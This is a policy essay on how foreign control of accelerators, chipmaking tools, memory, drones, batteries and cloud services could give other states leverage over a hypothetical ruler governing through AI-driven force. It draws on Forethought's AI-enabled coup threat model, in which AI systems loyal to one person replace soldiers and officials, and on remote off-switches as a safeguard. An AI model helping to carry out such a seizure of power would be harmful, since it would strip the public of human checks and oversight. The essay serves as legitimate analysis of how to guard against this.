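# Imported chips, computing services and spare parts as a foreign hold over a state ruled through automated force

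## What would a state ruled through automated force need from abroad?

An AI-ruled state is one in which a person or small group holds power mainly through machines rather than human soldiers, police and officials. It uses automated force, meaning drones, robots, sensors and software that watch, arrest or attack people with little human labour. No such state exists. Armies and police forces already buy much of this technology, but in every existing state people still pass on the orders and carry out most of them. Any claim about the weak points of an AI-ruled state therefore rests on analogy with recorded failures of data-centre hardware, armed forces that lost their suppliers, export bans on chips, and companies that withdrew AI services.

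Machines need parts, electricity, software and repair, and few countries provide all of these themselves. Another state may therefore be able to change the regime's behaviour by withholding something the regime needs.

### Rulers and the people they depend on

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, makes a detailed case for taking such a state seriously. It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. Even an ordinary dictator relies on other people, since armies need personnel, governments need civil servants and economies need workers. Any of these people can work slowly, leak information, strike or refuse orders, and the report counts human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders among the crucial checks on power in history. Advanced AI could remove that check, because a ruler could replace the people with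 AI systems loyal to him alone. Strikes would lose their force once machines did the work, and after the takeover he could discard even the supporters who had helped him.

The argument applies only if AI surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack, and robots can fully replace soldiers. According to Forethought, these capabilities are far beyond what existed in 2025. The army would not have to be wholly automated. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep other units from intervening.

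Most of the report concerns who would obey. It says much less about who would supply the machines, though it suggests spreading the supply chain for computing across several countries as one way to spread decisions about AI. That suggestion makes sense only if controlling part of the supply chain brings a share of the power. So a ruler who replaces soldiers with machines may come to rely on the suppliers instead.

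If the power to refuse does move from soldiers to foreign suppliers, it works differently. A soldier who will not fire stops that particular shooting. A foreign chip maker never hears of the order and can only stop selling, while drones that already contain its chips keep flying. But a ruler can jail a soldier or threaten his family, and has a much weaker hold on a company on another continent.

Foreign suppliers matter most to a regime that buys its machines. They would matter little after a coup in the country at the frontier of AI development, because the ruler there would control a good part of the supply chain. Forethought is particularly worried about a coup in that country, which it takes to be the United States now and possibly China later.

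### What automated force consists of

| Part | What it does | What may keep coming from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors (cameras, microphones, radar) | Detect people and help to identify them | Replacement units, lenses, image chips |
| On-board processors | Let a drone or camera recognise and steer without a link to a data centre | Replacement chips, software fixes |
| Drones and robots | Follow, block, arrest or attack people | Motors, batteries, gears, rotor blades |
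| Data centres | Run large AI models over what the sensors collect | Accelerators, memory, storage, cooling parts |
| Communications | Carry data inward and orders outward | Radios, network equipment, satellite service |
| AI models | Turn data into identifications, transcripts and plans | New versions, security fixes, or the whole model as an online service |

Every item in the table contains chips or runs on them, but the items do not all need the same kind. A chip is a piece of silicon that carries electronic circuits, and a fab is a factory that makes chips. Leading-edge chips come from the newest processes, which fit more circuits into the same area and do more calculation per unit of electricity. Mature chips come from older processes that many countries can buy or run. They are good enough for motor controllers, radios, power supplies and many cameras, so an embargo on leading-edge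 chips would not cut off the chips for much of a drone.

Large AI models are more demanding. A trained model consists mostly of weights, or parameters, which are a very long list of numbers set during training. Running the model, called inference, means repeatedly multiplying new data by those numbers. An accelerator, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Huawei Ascend chip, is a processor built to do a huge number of these multiplications at once. It sits idle when the numbers reach it too slowly, so manufacturers mount high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked in layers, right beside the processor. Few companies make HBM and few factories can make leading-edge chips, and any one of them can hold up production of the finished accelerator. The main suppliers in the chain are in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and China is building its own supply chain.

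Unlike hardware, model weights don't wear out, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without the developer. Training a large new model takes far more computing than answering a single query with an old one, so a regime content with existing models can skip the most compute-intensive step. A regime that has the weights can keep using a model without its developer's consent for as long as its accelerators last. If it instead sends its camera images to a foreign company's servers and gets names back, it needs that company's consent every day, even though the model may be the same.

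### Refusal, disablement and withdrawal

A foreign government can use its position as a supplier in three ways. It can stop the sale of new accelerators, drones or spare parts. It can disable goods already delivered, by sending a signal or letting a licence expire so that the hardware stops or slows down. Or it can withdraw a continuing service, such as rented computing, access to a model on the developer's servers, or a satellite link. These measures take effect at very different speeds, though news reports tend to call them all "sanctions".

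Refusing to supply equipment works slowly because it stops only future deliveries. The regime keeps what it has already bought, and that stock shrinks at the annual loss rate, the share of the equipment that becomes permanently unusable each year. In an example with invented numbers, a regime owns 100,000 accelerators and needs 60,000 to keep its surveillance and drones running. It loses 10 per cent of its remaining stock each year, it can neither import nor make replacements, and its needs do not grow. After *t* years it has 100,000 × 0.9^*t* accelerators left. The stock falls below 60,000 when *t* = ln 0.6 / ln 0.9, or about 4.8 years after the ban.

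If the regime had instead rented the same computing from a foreign cloud company, with no accelerators at home to fall back on, its shortage would begin on the day the service was withdrawn.

The effects can come sooner than that. A regime that owned only the 60,000 it needed would fall short as soon as the first ones failed, and one that had planned to double its surveillance within two years would lack the new machines it needed long before the old ones broke. Some withdrawn services also take longer than others to do harm. When a developer stops sending updates, the installed version keeps running but gradually becomes outdated, while a cloud company that closes an account stops the work running on it.

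Disablement could in principle act as fast as withdrawal, and it could affect goods the regime had already bought. It works only if the maker has built in a mechanism, the signal or licence check reaches the machine, and the owner has not found and removed the mechanism. To protect against coups, Forethought recommends that autonomous weapons carry a remote off-switch under human control, hard-coded so that it does not rely on the judgement of a neural network. The proposal concerns a country's own forces. In an exported weapon, a switch controlled by the exporter would give it a hold over the ruler, who would have every reason to look for the switch before paying.

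### How dependence turns into power

Economists and political scientists worked on this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), Albert O. Hirschman asked under what conditions, and through what policies, foreign trade works best as an instrument of national power. The book drew little attention, getting one short summary in the *American Political Science Review*, according to the economist Barry Eichengreen, who wrote in March 2026 about its return to favour. Eichengreen starts from what Hirschman called the "influence effect", by which a dominant state can arrange its trade so that an interruption hurts its partners more than it hurts the state itself.

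On that account, the power comes from unequal dependence, and the volume of trade is a poor guide to it. A regime might get all its accelerators from one chip company while buying only a tiny fraction of that company's output. The company would lose little revenue if the sales ended.

Hirschman looked at trading partners, while the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, looked at whole networks. They argue that businesses in search of efficiency tend to route money, data and goods through a few heavily connected hubs. Nobody designed these hubs as weapons, but a state with authority over one can use it that way. It can read what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, and it can limit or penalise others' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. In a supply chain, a chokepoint is a step controlled by so few suppliers that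 they can shut others out. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the benefit as a bargaining advantage, since the aim is to get something from the other side.

Farrell and Newman's main example of a hub is SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and banks struggled without it. To exploit a hub, a state also needs the domestic laws and agencies to give its companies orders. Farrell and Newman find that the United States and its allies could both watch financial messaging and cut others off from it, so long as they agreed among themselves. On the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information, but it lacked the domestic institutions to make them shut other states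 out.

This theory carries over only partly to chips. The article tests it on payment messages and internet traffic, and describes its own evidence on supply chains as anecdotal. It also says the theory is unlikely to fit commodities that many suppliers sell and that need no network infrastructure. Batteries and simple cameras look much like such commodities, but accelerators and cloud services do not. More important for an AI-ruled state, a regime can stockpile accelerators, which is impossible with payment messages.

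### When withholding becomes a lever

Edward Fishman, a specialist in economic warfare at the Council on Foreign Relations, gives three tests for a true chokepoint. As Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, has it, one country or a group of close allies must hold a dominant share of the market, the target must have no substitute in the short term, and the holder must be able to inflict much more pain than it suffers. Put together with Hirschman's inequality and the network argument, and with the warehouse added, these tests yield four conditions for a foreign lever over an AI-ruled state:

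1. The regime needs the good or service to keep its automated force working.
2. It has no substitute.
3. The suppliers act together.
4. The shortage bites before the regime adapts.

A shortage of drone parts directly affects the ruler's own police, whereas ordinary trade sanctions often hurt the population first and the ruler only indirectly. But the ruler can requisition equipment within the country. If banks and universities own accelerator chips, the police can take them, so the state's need for imports depends on the whole country's stock.

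Countries have sometimes ended a heavy dependence on imports by finding substitutes. In January 2020 the United States imported roughly three-quarters of its medical masks from China and made under a tenth of what it needed. Within a year of the outbreak, as Fishman recounts, American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. He concludes that masks were never a chokepoint, because they are simple and take little capital to make. AI chips are complex and expensive to produce, and by his figures Nvidia holds more than 85 per cent of the market. Still, a substitute doesn't have to be as good as the original. A ruler who wants to find protesters in a crowd may manage with older chips and a mediocre model.

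A joint cutoff depends on its least willing member. Farrell and Newman note that when the hubs lie in several jurisdictions, the states that hold them may have to coordinate. Coordination is harder with goods, because a single supplier that keeps selling can serve the customer the others have cut off. Whether a supplier keeps to the cutoff depends largely on how much money it stands to lose. China earned about $3.4 billion from exports of rare-earth elements and magnets in 2024. Fishman cites an estimate by researchers at the US Geological Survey that a 30 per cent disruption in the supply of just one of those elements, neodymium, would cost the American economy more than $600 billion. A supplier that loses so much less than its customer can keep withholding goods for a long time, but retaliation can remove that advantage. *The Weaponized World Economy*, Farrell and Newman's later essay in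 Foreign Affairs, describes a United States facing other powers that have chokepoints of their own. An AI-ruled state with a friend among those powers would not face its suppliers alone.

Under the condition about speed, a cut-off gives leverage only if the regime becomes unable to do what it must before it finds another source. Fishman observes that targets start to adapt as soon as a restriction takes effect, and that tightening step by step usually yields less and less. The time needed to adapt varies enormously with the good. He gives nine years as the typical time for a rare-earth mining project to reach production. In the illustration above, the regime has 4.8 years of spare accelerators. If it could replace its suppliers as fast as American factories replaced Chinese masks, it would never run short, but if it needed as long as a mine does, it would go short for about four years.

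A shortage can hurt a state without making its ruler comply. Fishman distinguishes economic measures meant to change a government's policy from those meant only to weaken it. He puts the American chip controls on China in the second group because, under both Biden and Trump, they served to hold back Chinese technology rather than to bargain for a change in behaviour. The largest experiment with chip embargoes so far therefore offers some evidence about whether a cut-off hurts, but little about whether it makes a ruler give way. The two aims can also conflict. A government that wants to threaten a cut-off later does best to let the dependence grow now, but every accelerator it sells in the meantime adds to the stock that the ruler could rely on during a cut-off.

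The AI that Forethought describes could replace human soldiers, and it could also design and manufacture weapons without human workers. A regime with such AI would presumably use it to work on its supply problem too, and might adapt in much less time than any mine or fab has taken to build so far. A regime whose machines could police a capital but not run a chip industry would not have this help.

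## Which countries and companies could refuse to supply it?

An AI-ruled state would buy from two industries. Companies in the United States and a few of its allies make the most advanced AI chips. China makes most of the cameras, motors, batteries and small drones that a police force would use, and sells them cheaply.

Governments can break a supply chain by getting every capable supplier at a single step to refuse. Only three companies can supply the memory in an accelerator, and only one can supply the machines that print the finest circuits.

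### How an accelerator gets made

Nvidia designs accelerators but does not manufacture them. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that Nvidia's chips made up 62.5 per cent of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026, and Google's 25.4 per cent. Fishman's figure for Nvidia is higher, probably because Epoch also counts the processors Google builds for its own data centres. AMD sells the same kind of chip as Nvidia, but its data-centre business took in only $8.5 billion in the three months to September, against Nvidia's $89 billion in the three months to July. Google and Amazon mostly rent out their chips through their cloud services, so a regime that wanted the hardware in its own buildings would go to Nvidia or AMD. All four companies are American, so switching between them would still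 leave the regime dependent on the United States.

Nvidia loses little by turning a customer away while it cannot meet demand. The Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES estimates that Chinese users provided 15 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre business, including smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. After Washington tightened its rules in November 2026, DIGITIMES cut its forecast of Nvidia's 2027 shipments by only 500,000 chips, or 5 to 6 per cent. It expected no effect on 2026 sales because other buyers were waiting, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追* (2026).

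Engineers use specialised design software to lay out the tens of billions of transistors in an accelerator. Three companies hold about three-quarters of the market for this software: Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but based in Oregon. In late May 2025 the US government stopped their sales to China. It lifted the ban about five weeks later, as part of a truce in which China allowed more rare earth exports.

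The finished design goes to a fab, which prints it onto a disc of silicon by projecting patterns of light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes machines that use it. The Dutch government has not let ASML ship one to China. Nikon and Canon, in Japan, also make older types of lithography machine.

TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors, and many of its rivals', in Taiwan. It took a record 72.5 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung took 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC 5.4 per cent, according to TrendForce figures in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Those shares cover chips made with both older and newer processes. TSMC is even more dominant in the newest processes, where its only close competitors are Samsung and Intel.

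The last scarce ingredient is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix had 50 per cent of HBM revenue in the same quarter, Samsung 33 per cent and the American company Micron 18 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026), whose rounded shares add up to 101. Three months earlier SK Hynix had 58 per cent. SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, so the competition that helps Nvidia would not help a regime that the South Korean government had decided to cut off.

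A regime that buys finished accelerators never deals with ASML or Synopsys, but their refusals to sell affect it indirectly by limiting who else could build accelerators for it.

### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Many accelerators never enter the United States, so ordinary export law, which covers goods leaving the country, does not apply to them. The US government controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to a foreign-made item only if it meets two conditions. The item must have been made directly with certain US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment is itself a product of US technology. It must also be going to a country, company or use that the rule lists.

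A Taiwanese fab that makes a controlled type of chip to a European design would need a licence from Washington before shipping it to a buyer in a listed country. It would need one because it etches and inspects its silicon with machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

The rule worked against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, in 2020. The United States extended it in May to chips made for Huawei, and by mid-September TSMC had stopped supplying them, although neither company is American. American police have no authority in Taiwan, but TSMC complied because Washington could fine it or cut it off from the machines, software and servicing it needs every week. Washington's power over TSMC's customers depends on its longer-standing control over chipmaking tools, and would weaken if fabs could buy equally good tools elsewhere.

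The US Commerce Department extended its chip controls again on 19 November 2026 with an interim rule, described in the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule restricts Chinese companies' remote use of chips. It also requires fabs and packaging firms worldwide to get a licence before handing over certain advanced chips, unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status. Designers based outside a list of trusted countries cannot qualify as authorized, and even Israel is not on that list. So a regime could not avoid relying on Nvidia by hiring engineers to design its own accelerator and ordering it from TSMC.

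The state also could not count on importing controlled chips inside other products. American export controls normally don't apply to a foreign product that contains only a small share of American content. According to Holland & Knight, exporters may not use that exemption for controlled chips if they have reason to know that the product will end up in a data centre the new rule restricts.

Many of these controls apply to countries under American arms embargoes, including China. If a country outside this group came under automated rule, it could keep ordering until the US government added it.

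### Two bills in the American defence budget

Congress is close to writing some of the limits into law, which would make them harder for a president to trade away. In early December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval the sponsors needed from congressional leaders, Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg. Both chambers must still pass the package and the president must sign it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Donald Trump also wants the money in the bill, as Darrell West of the Brookings Institution notes in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

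The AI Overwatch Act would bar Nvidia and other chipmakers from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, which the Trump administration has licensed for China case by case. The act would also try to stop Chinese AI companies from using such chips remotely in other countries' data centres. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), the version that a House committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January would also require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before granting certain licences, which Congress could block by joint resolution.

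The Match Act deals with the machines that make chips. It would restrict further what ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron can sell to China. American officials would first negotiate with the allied governments, and afterwards the administration would have to impose the controls on foreign companies directly. An earlier draft would have forbidden ASML's engineers to maintain restricted machines already in Chinese fabs, but under the current text they would need American permission. (The Chip Security Act, the third bill, would require a way of tracking exported chips.)

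For an AI-ruled state outside China, the Overwatch Act would matter only if the state counted as a country of concern. The Match Act could affect it either way, because it would slow down China, the one country that might sell accelerators to a customer Washington had refused. The Match Act would also put a heavier burden on America's partners than on Nvidia. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China. Nvidia made $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips there in the three months to October, less than 3 per cent of what its data-centre business earned in an earlier quarter.

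A former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that such laws defeat their own purpose. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites with no American parts and advertising them as free of American controls, and the American satellite industry lost business. He expects chip customers to avoid American technology in the same way. The satellite case shows that buyers will pay to escape a supplier's veto, but those buyers could turn to established manufacturers in other countries. For now, a government that wants a large number of accelerators without American technology can turn only to China.

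### What the Gulf states received

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are the clearest examples of rich states that import their AI hardware. Both made agreements with the Trump administration in May 2025. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, gives the main terms. The Emirates would get a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the United States would let them import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Saudi arrangement consisted of agreements between companies, with more than $80 billion in cross-border investment. Two months later, the two sides were still working out the security measures.

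The Emirati government itself would hold fewer chips than the headline number. Under the draft terms, about a fifth would go to G42, the Emirates' main AI company, and most of the rest to American companies running data centres in the country. The Emirates also promised to invest in data centres in the United States. G42 had already made a concession when Microsoft bought a stake in it in 2024, agreeing to remove Huawei equipment from its systems.

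Deliveries then came in instalments. In November 2025, six months after the announcement, the US Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, for G42 and the same number for Humain, the Saudi state's AI company. Both had to accept security and reporting requirements. The November 2026 rule added a licence requirement for chips going to the Emirates, except in deals that involve only companies Washington has approved in advance.

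Selling chips in batches is a sensible way to supply a customer the seller doesn't fully trust. A regime that received 500,000 chips at once could withstand a long ban, whereas one that receives them in batches must keep its supplier satisfied to get the next licence. But the chips are in the UAE, whoever owns them. If the government seized the American-run data centres, it would have hundreds of thousands of accelerators, and its suppliers could do little except stop sending more.

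### Would Huawei sell to a customer that Washington had refused?

In mid-2025 Huawei had very few AI chips to offer foreign buyers. Bangkok Post's *Huawei seeks AI chip customers in Middle East, Thailand* reports that Huawei offered its older Ascend 910B chips, in the low thousands, to possible buyers in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but closed no deals. It was keeping the better 910C for Chinese companies. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia had just arranged to buy well over a million American chips, and the Emirati institutions that Huawei approached showed no interest.

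A senior American official said then that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips that year, but Huawei shipped 812,000 accelerators in China in 2025, a fifth of a market of about 4 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026). Part of the gap may come from a stockpile of some 2.9 million unfinished processors that Huawei had obtained from TSMC, which the official did not count. The former congressman in Townhall gives a figure of 572,000 for the first half of 2026, without citing a source.

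Nvidia supplied 2.2 million of the AI chips China bought in 2025 but has since almost disappeared from the market, leaving Chinese makers with a large shortfall to fill. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reports that Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 per cent and told customers that components were scarce. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for a single data centre in Inner Mongolia.

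Foreign governments have begun to consider Huawei as a supplier. Malaysia is leaning towards Huawei's 910C chip for a national AI project worth about $494 million, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. It would be the first government known to have officially chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones. American officials have warned all countries that using the 910C may break American export rules, so Malaysia would be openly defying that warning. Huawei is also bidding to build a data centre for the Egyptian government, and Washington is preparing a rival offer.

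Whether these numbers would be useful depends on the size of the customer. At the pace of early 2026, Huawei ships about 1.14 million accelerators a year. To match the Emirates' 500,000 a year, it would have to export more than two-fifths of its output while its Chinese customers went short, which is hard to imagine. A smaller police state would be easier to supply. If the invented regime that needs 60,000 accelerators loses 10 per cent of them a year, its needs don't grow and one Ascend chip can do the work of each chip it replaces, it must find 6,000 new chips a year. That is about half of one per cent of Huawei's shipments, and not far above the lots Huawei was offering in 2025. Equipping the regime from nothing would take about 5 per cent of a year's output. For comparison, India's national AI programme has some 38,000 accelerators, all foreign, according to *What Middle Powers Risk When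 AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026).

Assuming that one Huawei chip can replace one Nvidia chip is generous to Huawei. Its chips trail Nvidia's by a generation or more, so the regime would need more of them and more electricity. It would also have to move its programs to Huawei's software, since code written for Nvidia chips does not run on Huawei's Ascend chips without changes. But the switch would be easier for a regime that only wants to run models, not train them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that DeepSeek still trains largely on Nvidia hardware but does much of its inference on Chinese chips, and that it adapted V4, its open-weight model of April 2026, to Huawei's processors before release. The regime could therefore download a model that already works on Huawei's chips.

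Huawei could probably supply a regime that needed only a few thousand chips a year, if Beijing were willing to spare them. No such sale is publicly known yet, and Chinese policy limits supply to a customer of that size more than Chinese capacity does.

### The police force's shopping list

China has the stronger position in cheaper equipment. DJI, based in Shenzhen, sells most of the world's small civilian drones; estimates usually put its share at 70 per cent or more. The two largest makers of surveillance cameras, Hikvision and Dahua, are also Chinese. China makes more than three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries and about nine-tenths of the rare-earth magnets used in small, powerful electric motors. A drone assembled in Turkey or the United States may still use Chinese motors and a Chinese battery.

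Mature chips don't fit this pattern so well. China's three largest contract chipmakers together took only about 8.5 per cent of world contract revenue in the second quarter of 2026, down from a peak of roughly 9.7 per cent in 2022, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). That figure understates their share of the market for cheap chips, because the total includes TSMC's very expensive ones. But companies in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan also make mature chips, so a complete refusal would need all of those governments and Beijing to agree.

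A shortage of particular mature chips can still disrupt production. In October 2025, Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in southern China after the Dutch government took control of the chipmaker from its Chinese owner. The parts cost cents and other companies make similar ones, but carmakers could not quickly substitute those in finished designs, and Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico that month.

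In September 2023 China began requiring export licences for certain drone engines, infrared cameras, radars, lasers and radio links, and for some long-range drones. A year later it revised the list and banned the export of any civilian drone that the seller knew was for military use. By the end of 2024 Chinese manufacturers were also cutting back deliveries of motors, batteries and flight controllers to American and European buyers. The ban on military use would not necessarily stop a ruler from buying drones to follow his own citizens, since he could truthfully say that they were for the police. China could still refuse him licences for the listed parts if it chose to.

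China was willing to cut off supplies to Skydio, an American company that makes small drones for police forces and armies. On 10 October 2024 it announced sanctions against Skydio over sales to Taiwan, where the company's only customer was the national fire agency. Skydio builds its drones in California and had moved most of its purchasing out of China, but it still got its batteries there. Within three weeks its chief executive, Adam Bry, told customers that each new drone would come with only one battery and that he expected no new battery supplier before the following spring.

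One battery keeps Skydio's main model in the air for about 40 minutes at best. A police crew with only one battery must land the drone and wait for it to charge instead of swapping in a fresh one. Drones that customers already had, along with their spare batteries, were unaffected, but the sanctions cut into new deliveries almost at once, and Skydio estimated that this would last about half a year. This happened even though the company was well funded, could look for batteries in friendly countries, and had seen the danger early enough to move its sourcing of nearly everything else.

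Beijing has more kinds of goods to withhold than Washington does. A ruler who bought his drones from China and his accelerators from the United States would give each government a hold over a different part of his police. If he replaced the American accelerators with Huawei's Ascend chips, he would no longer need American approval, but both his data centres and his drones would depend on Beijing. Gupta points out that Chinese companies must by law cooperate with the state's security services on demand, so the ruler could not expect Huawei to keep supplying him if Beijing told it to stop.

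## How fast do AI chips and servers wear out?

How soon a ban on new accelerators would hurt the regime depends largely on what share of its existing ones it loses each year. Published figures range from under 1 per cent a year to the claim that no data-centre GPU lasts more than three years, mostly because people count different events as failures.

### Interruptions, faults, losses and upgrades

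| Event | Example | What the operator does | Is the chip lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted job | A memory error crashes a program | Restarts the program, often on another server | No |
| Repairable fault | A GPU stops responding because of a loose connection | Resets, reseats or repairs it | Not if someone can do the repair |
| Permanent failure | A GPU will not start any more | Replaces it | Yes |
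| Economic replacement | A newer chip does more work with the same electricity | Sells, moves or scraps the old one | Only if the owner scraps it |

Only permanent failures belong in the annual loss rate, but most published figures are for interruptions, which depend heavily on how many chips work on one job. When a thousand GPUs train a model together, they keep exchanging results, so a fault in one can stop them all. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, report that on Meta's research computers a job using 1,024 GPUs ran for 7.9 hours on average before something failed, while a job using eight equally reliable GPUs ran for 47.7 days. A police state that mostly runs finished models could split the work into many small jobs and would have far fewer interruptions than a company training a new model.

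Whether a fault can be repaired depends partly on who owns the chip. Meta's engineers class hardware faults as permanent when a vendor has to repair or replace the part. A regime under embargo could not get the vendor's help, so it could lose a GPU to a fault that an ordinary customer would only have to wait to get fixed. The same is true of some software faults. In late 2023 a bug in the driver, the program through which a server controls its GPUs, caused more failed jobs on one of Meta's clusters than anything else until engineers fixed it. A regime that could not get the fix would have to go back to an older driver, which might not work any better.

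### What breaks inside a server

An H100, the Nvidia accelerator that most of the recent failure records describe, can turn 700 watts of electricity into heat. Silicon, solder and circuit board expand by different amounts as the chip warms up, so each cycle of heating and cooling strains the joints between them. After enough cycles, a joint may crack or a contact may come loose. The server then logs that the GPU has "fallen off the bus", meaning the main processor can no longer reach it. Sometimes a technician can fix this by pushing the card back into its socket, but repairing a cracked joint under the chip takes specialist soldering equipment.

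Heat or a cosmic ray can flip a bit in a GPU's memory without doing lasting damage, but a memory cell can also be defective or worn. The H100 and its predecessor, the A100, store extra check bits that let them correct one wrong bit and detect two. If a GPU can't correct an error, it retires the affected row of memory and uses a spare, as long as it has a suitable one left. Its high-bandwidth memory is in the same package as the processor, so a repair shop can't swap it like a memory module in an office computer, and most owners can't use the GPU once that memory is ruined.

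Fans wear out at the bearings, and the capacitors in power supplies slowly dry out. Both are cheap and easy to replace, but a server without working ones overheats or shuts down.

Engineers expect a stock of machines to fail often at first, because some leave the factory with defects. They expect failures to then stay low and fairly steady for some years before rising again as parts wear out. Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, showed the early part of this pattern. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delta's GPUs logged a serious error about every nine minutes during testing, and every 1.4 hours after engineers had replaced bad parts and fixed software. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, likewise attributes a higher chance of faulty GPUs to the newness of the cluster used for training.

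Early failures matter less to a regime that buys its chips openly and tests them before any ban, because it can return the bad ones, which it can't count on doing with smuggled chips. Late failures matter more to an embargoed regime because, unlike other customers, it will want to run its chips until they fail. On Delta, Cui and colleagues found no clear trend in the error rate once normal service had begun, so any wear-out there would have come after the two and a half years they observed.

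### Where the figure of 9 per cent comes from

The most quoted failure rate for AI chips derives from Meta's training of Llama 3, a large language model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of that work and lists 419 unexpected interruptions. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' HBM. (The paper prints the 148 as 30.1 per cent of the total, though it comes to 35.3 per cent. The individual counts add up to exactly 419, so the mistake is probably in the percentage.) Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, an article for Tom's Hardware, turned the two counts into a yearly rate for the 16,384 H100s in the cluster:

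(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 0.091

That is about 9 per cent a year. Shilov multiplies this by three to get 27 per cent over three years, although a stock that loses 9 per cent of what remains each year would lose about 25 per cent.

The sum is right, but the 220 events are interruptions, and Meta's list doesn't show how many led to a GPU being discarded. One bad GPU can interrupt a training run several times before anyone removes it, and a GPU that crashed may work again after a reset. The paper adds that staff had to intervene substantially only three times, and automation handled the rest. This is weaker evidence of recovery than it sounds, since automation can handle a dead GPU by moving the work to a spare server.

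The 9 per cent also leaves out 48 interruptions from other GPU problems, which involved the small fast memory on the chip, a helper processor, heat contacts and sensors, or calculations that went wrong without an error message. With those included, the same formula gives 11 per cent.

Meta's later experience shows how much such a failure rate depends on upkeep. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a run on about 32,000 GPUs with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. Faulty GPUs caused 50 interruptions and faulty high-bandwidth memory (HBM) caused 155, together 30 per cent of the total. If each server held eight GPUs, the Llama 3 formula gives a rate of about 3 per cent a year, a third of the earlier rate.

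The engineers credit this partly to fixing particular faults and partly to isolating misbehaving GPUs aggressively. But isolating a GPU takes it out of service, at least for a while, so interruptions can fall even as the number of unusable chips rises. The same run had 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors, and investigators traced them all to seven servers. Counting each interruption as a broken server would have given about five times the true number.

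The rest of the hardware interrupted Meta's Llama 3 run much less often. Network cards, disks, power supplies, ordinary processors and memory, and a few other server parts together caused 21 interruptions, and switches and cables caused 35. Network failures were also rare at Alibaba, the Chinese cloud company. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that 0.057 per cent of Alibaba's links between servers and their nearest switches failed each month, and 0.051 per cent of those switches crashed or had a critical error. Both rates come to less than 1 per cent a year. Many companies make these parts, so it would be hard to cut off the supply with an embargo. The regime would still need people who could fit them, because when a server's main board fails, its GPUs sit idle until someone moves them to another server.

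### How many GPUs did operators replace?

Replacement records give a much closer estimate of the loss rate, and the best source of them is the Delta study. Cui and colleagues followed 448 A100s for 895 days, from October 2022 to March 2025, and 608 H100s for the last 146 of those days. They searched the system logs for serious GPU errors, merged identical messages logged within five seconds of each other, and checked which errors coincided with failed jobs.

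Over 895 days, Delta's 448 A100s logged 14,821 critical errors. Well over half were errors in memory management, which a bug in a user's program can also cause. Delta's operators replaced four of the A100s in that period, each because it would no longer start. That is a yearly replacement rate of about 0.4 per cent.

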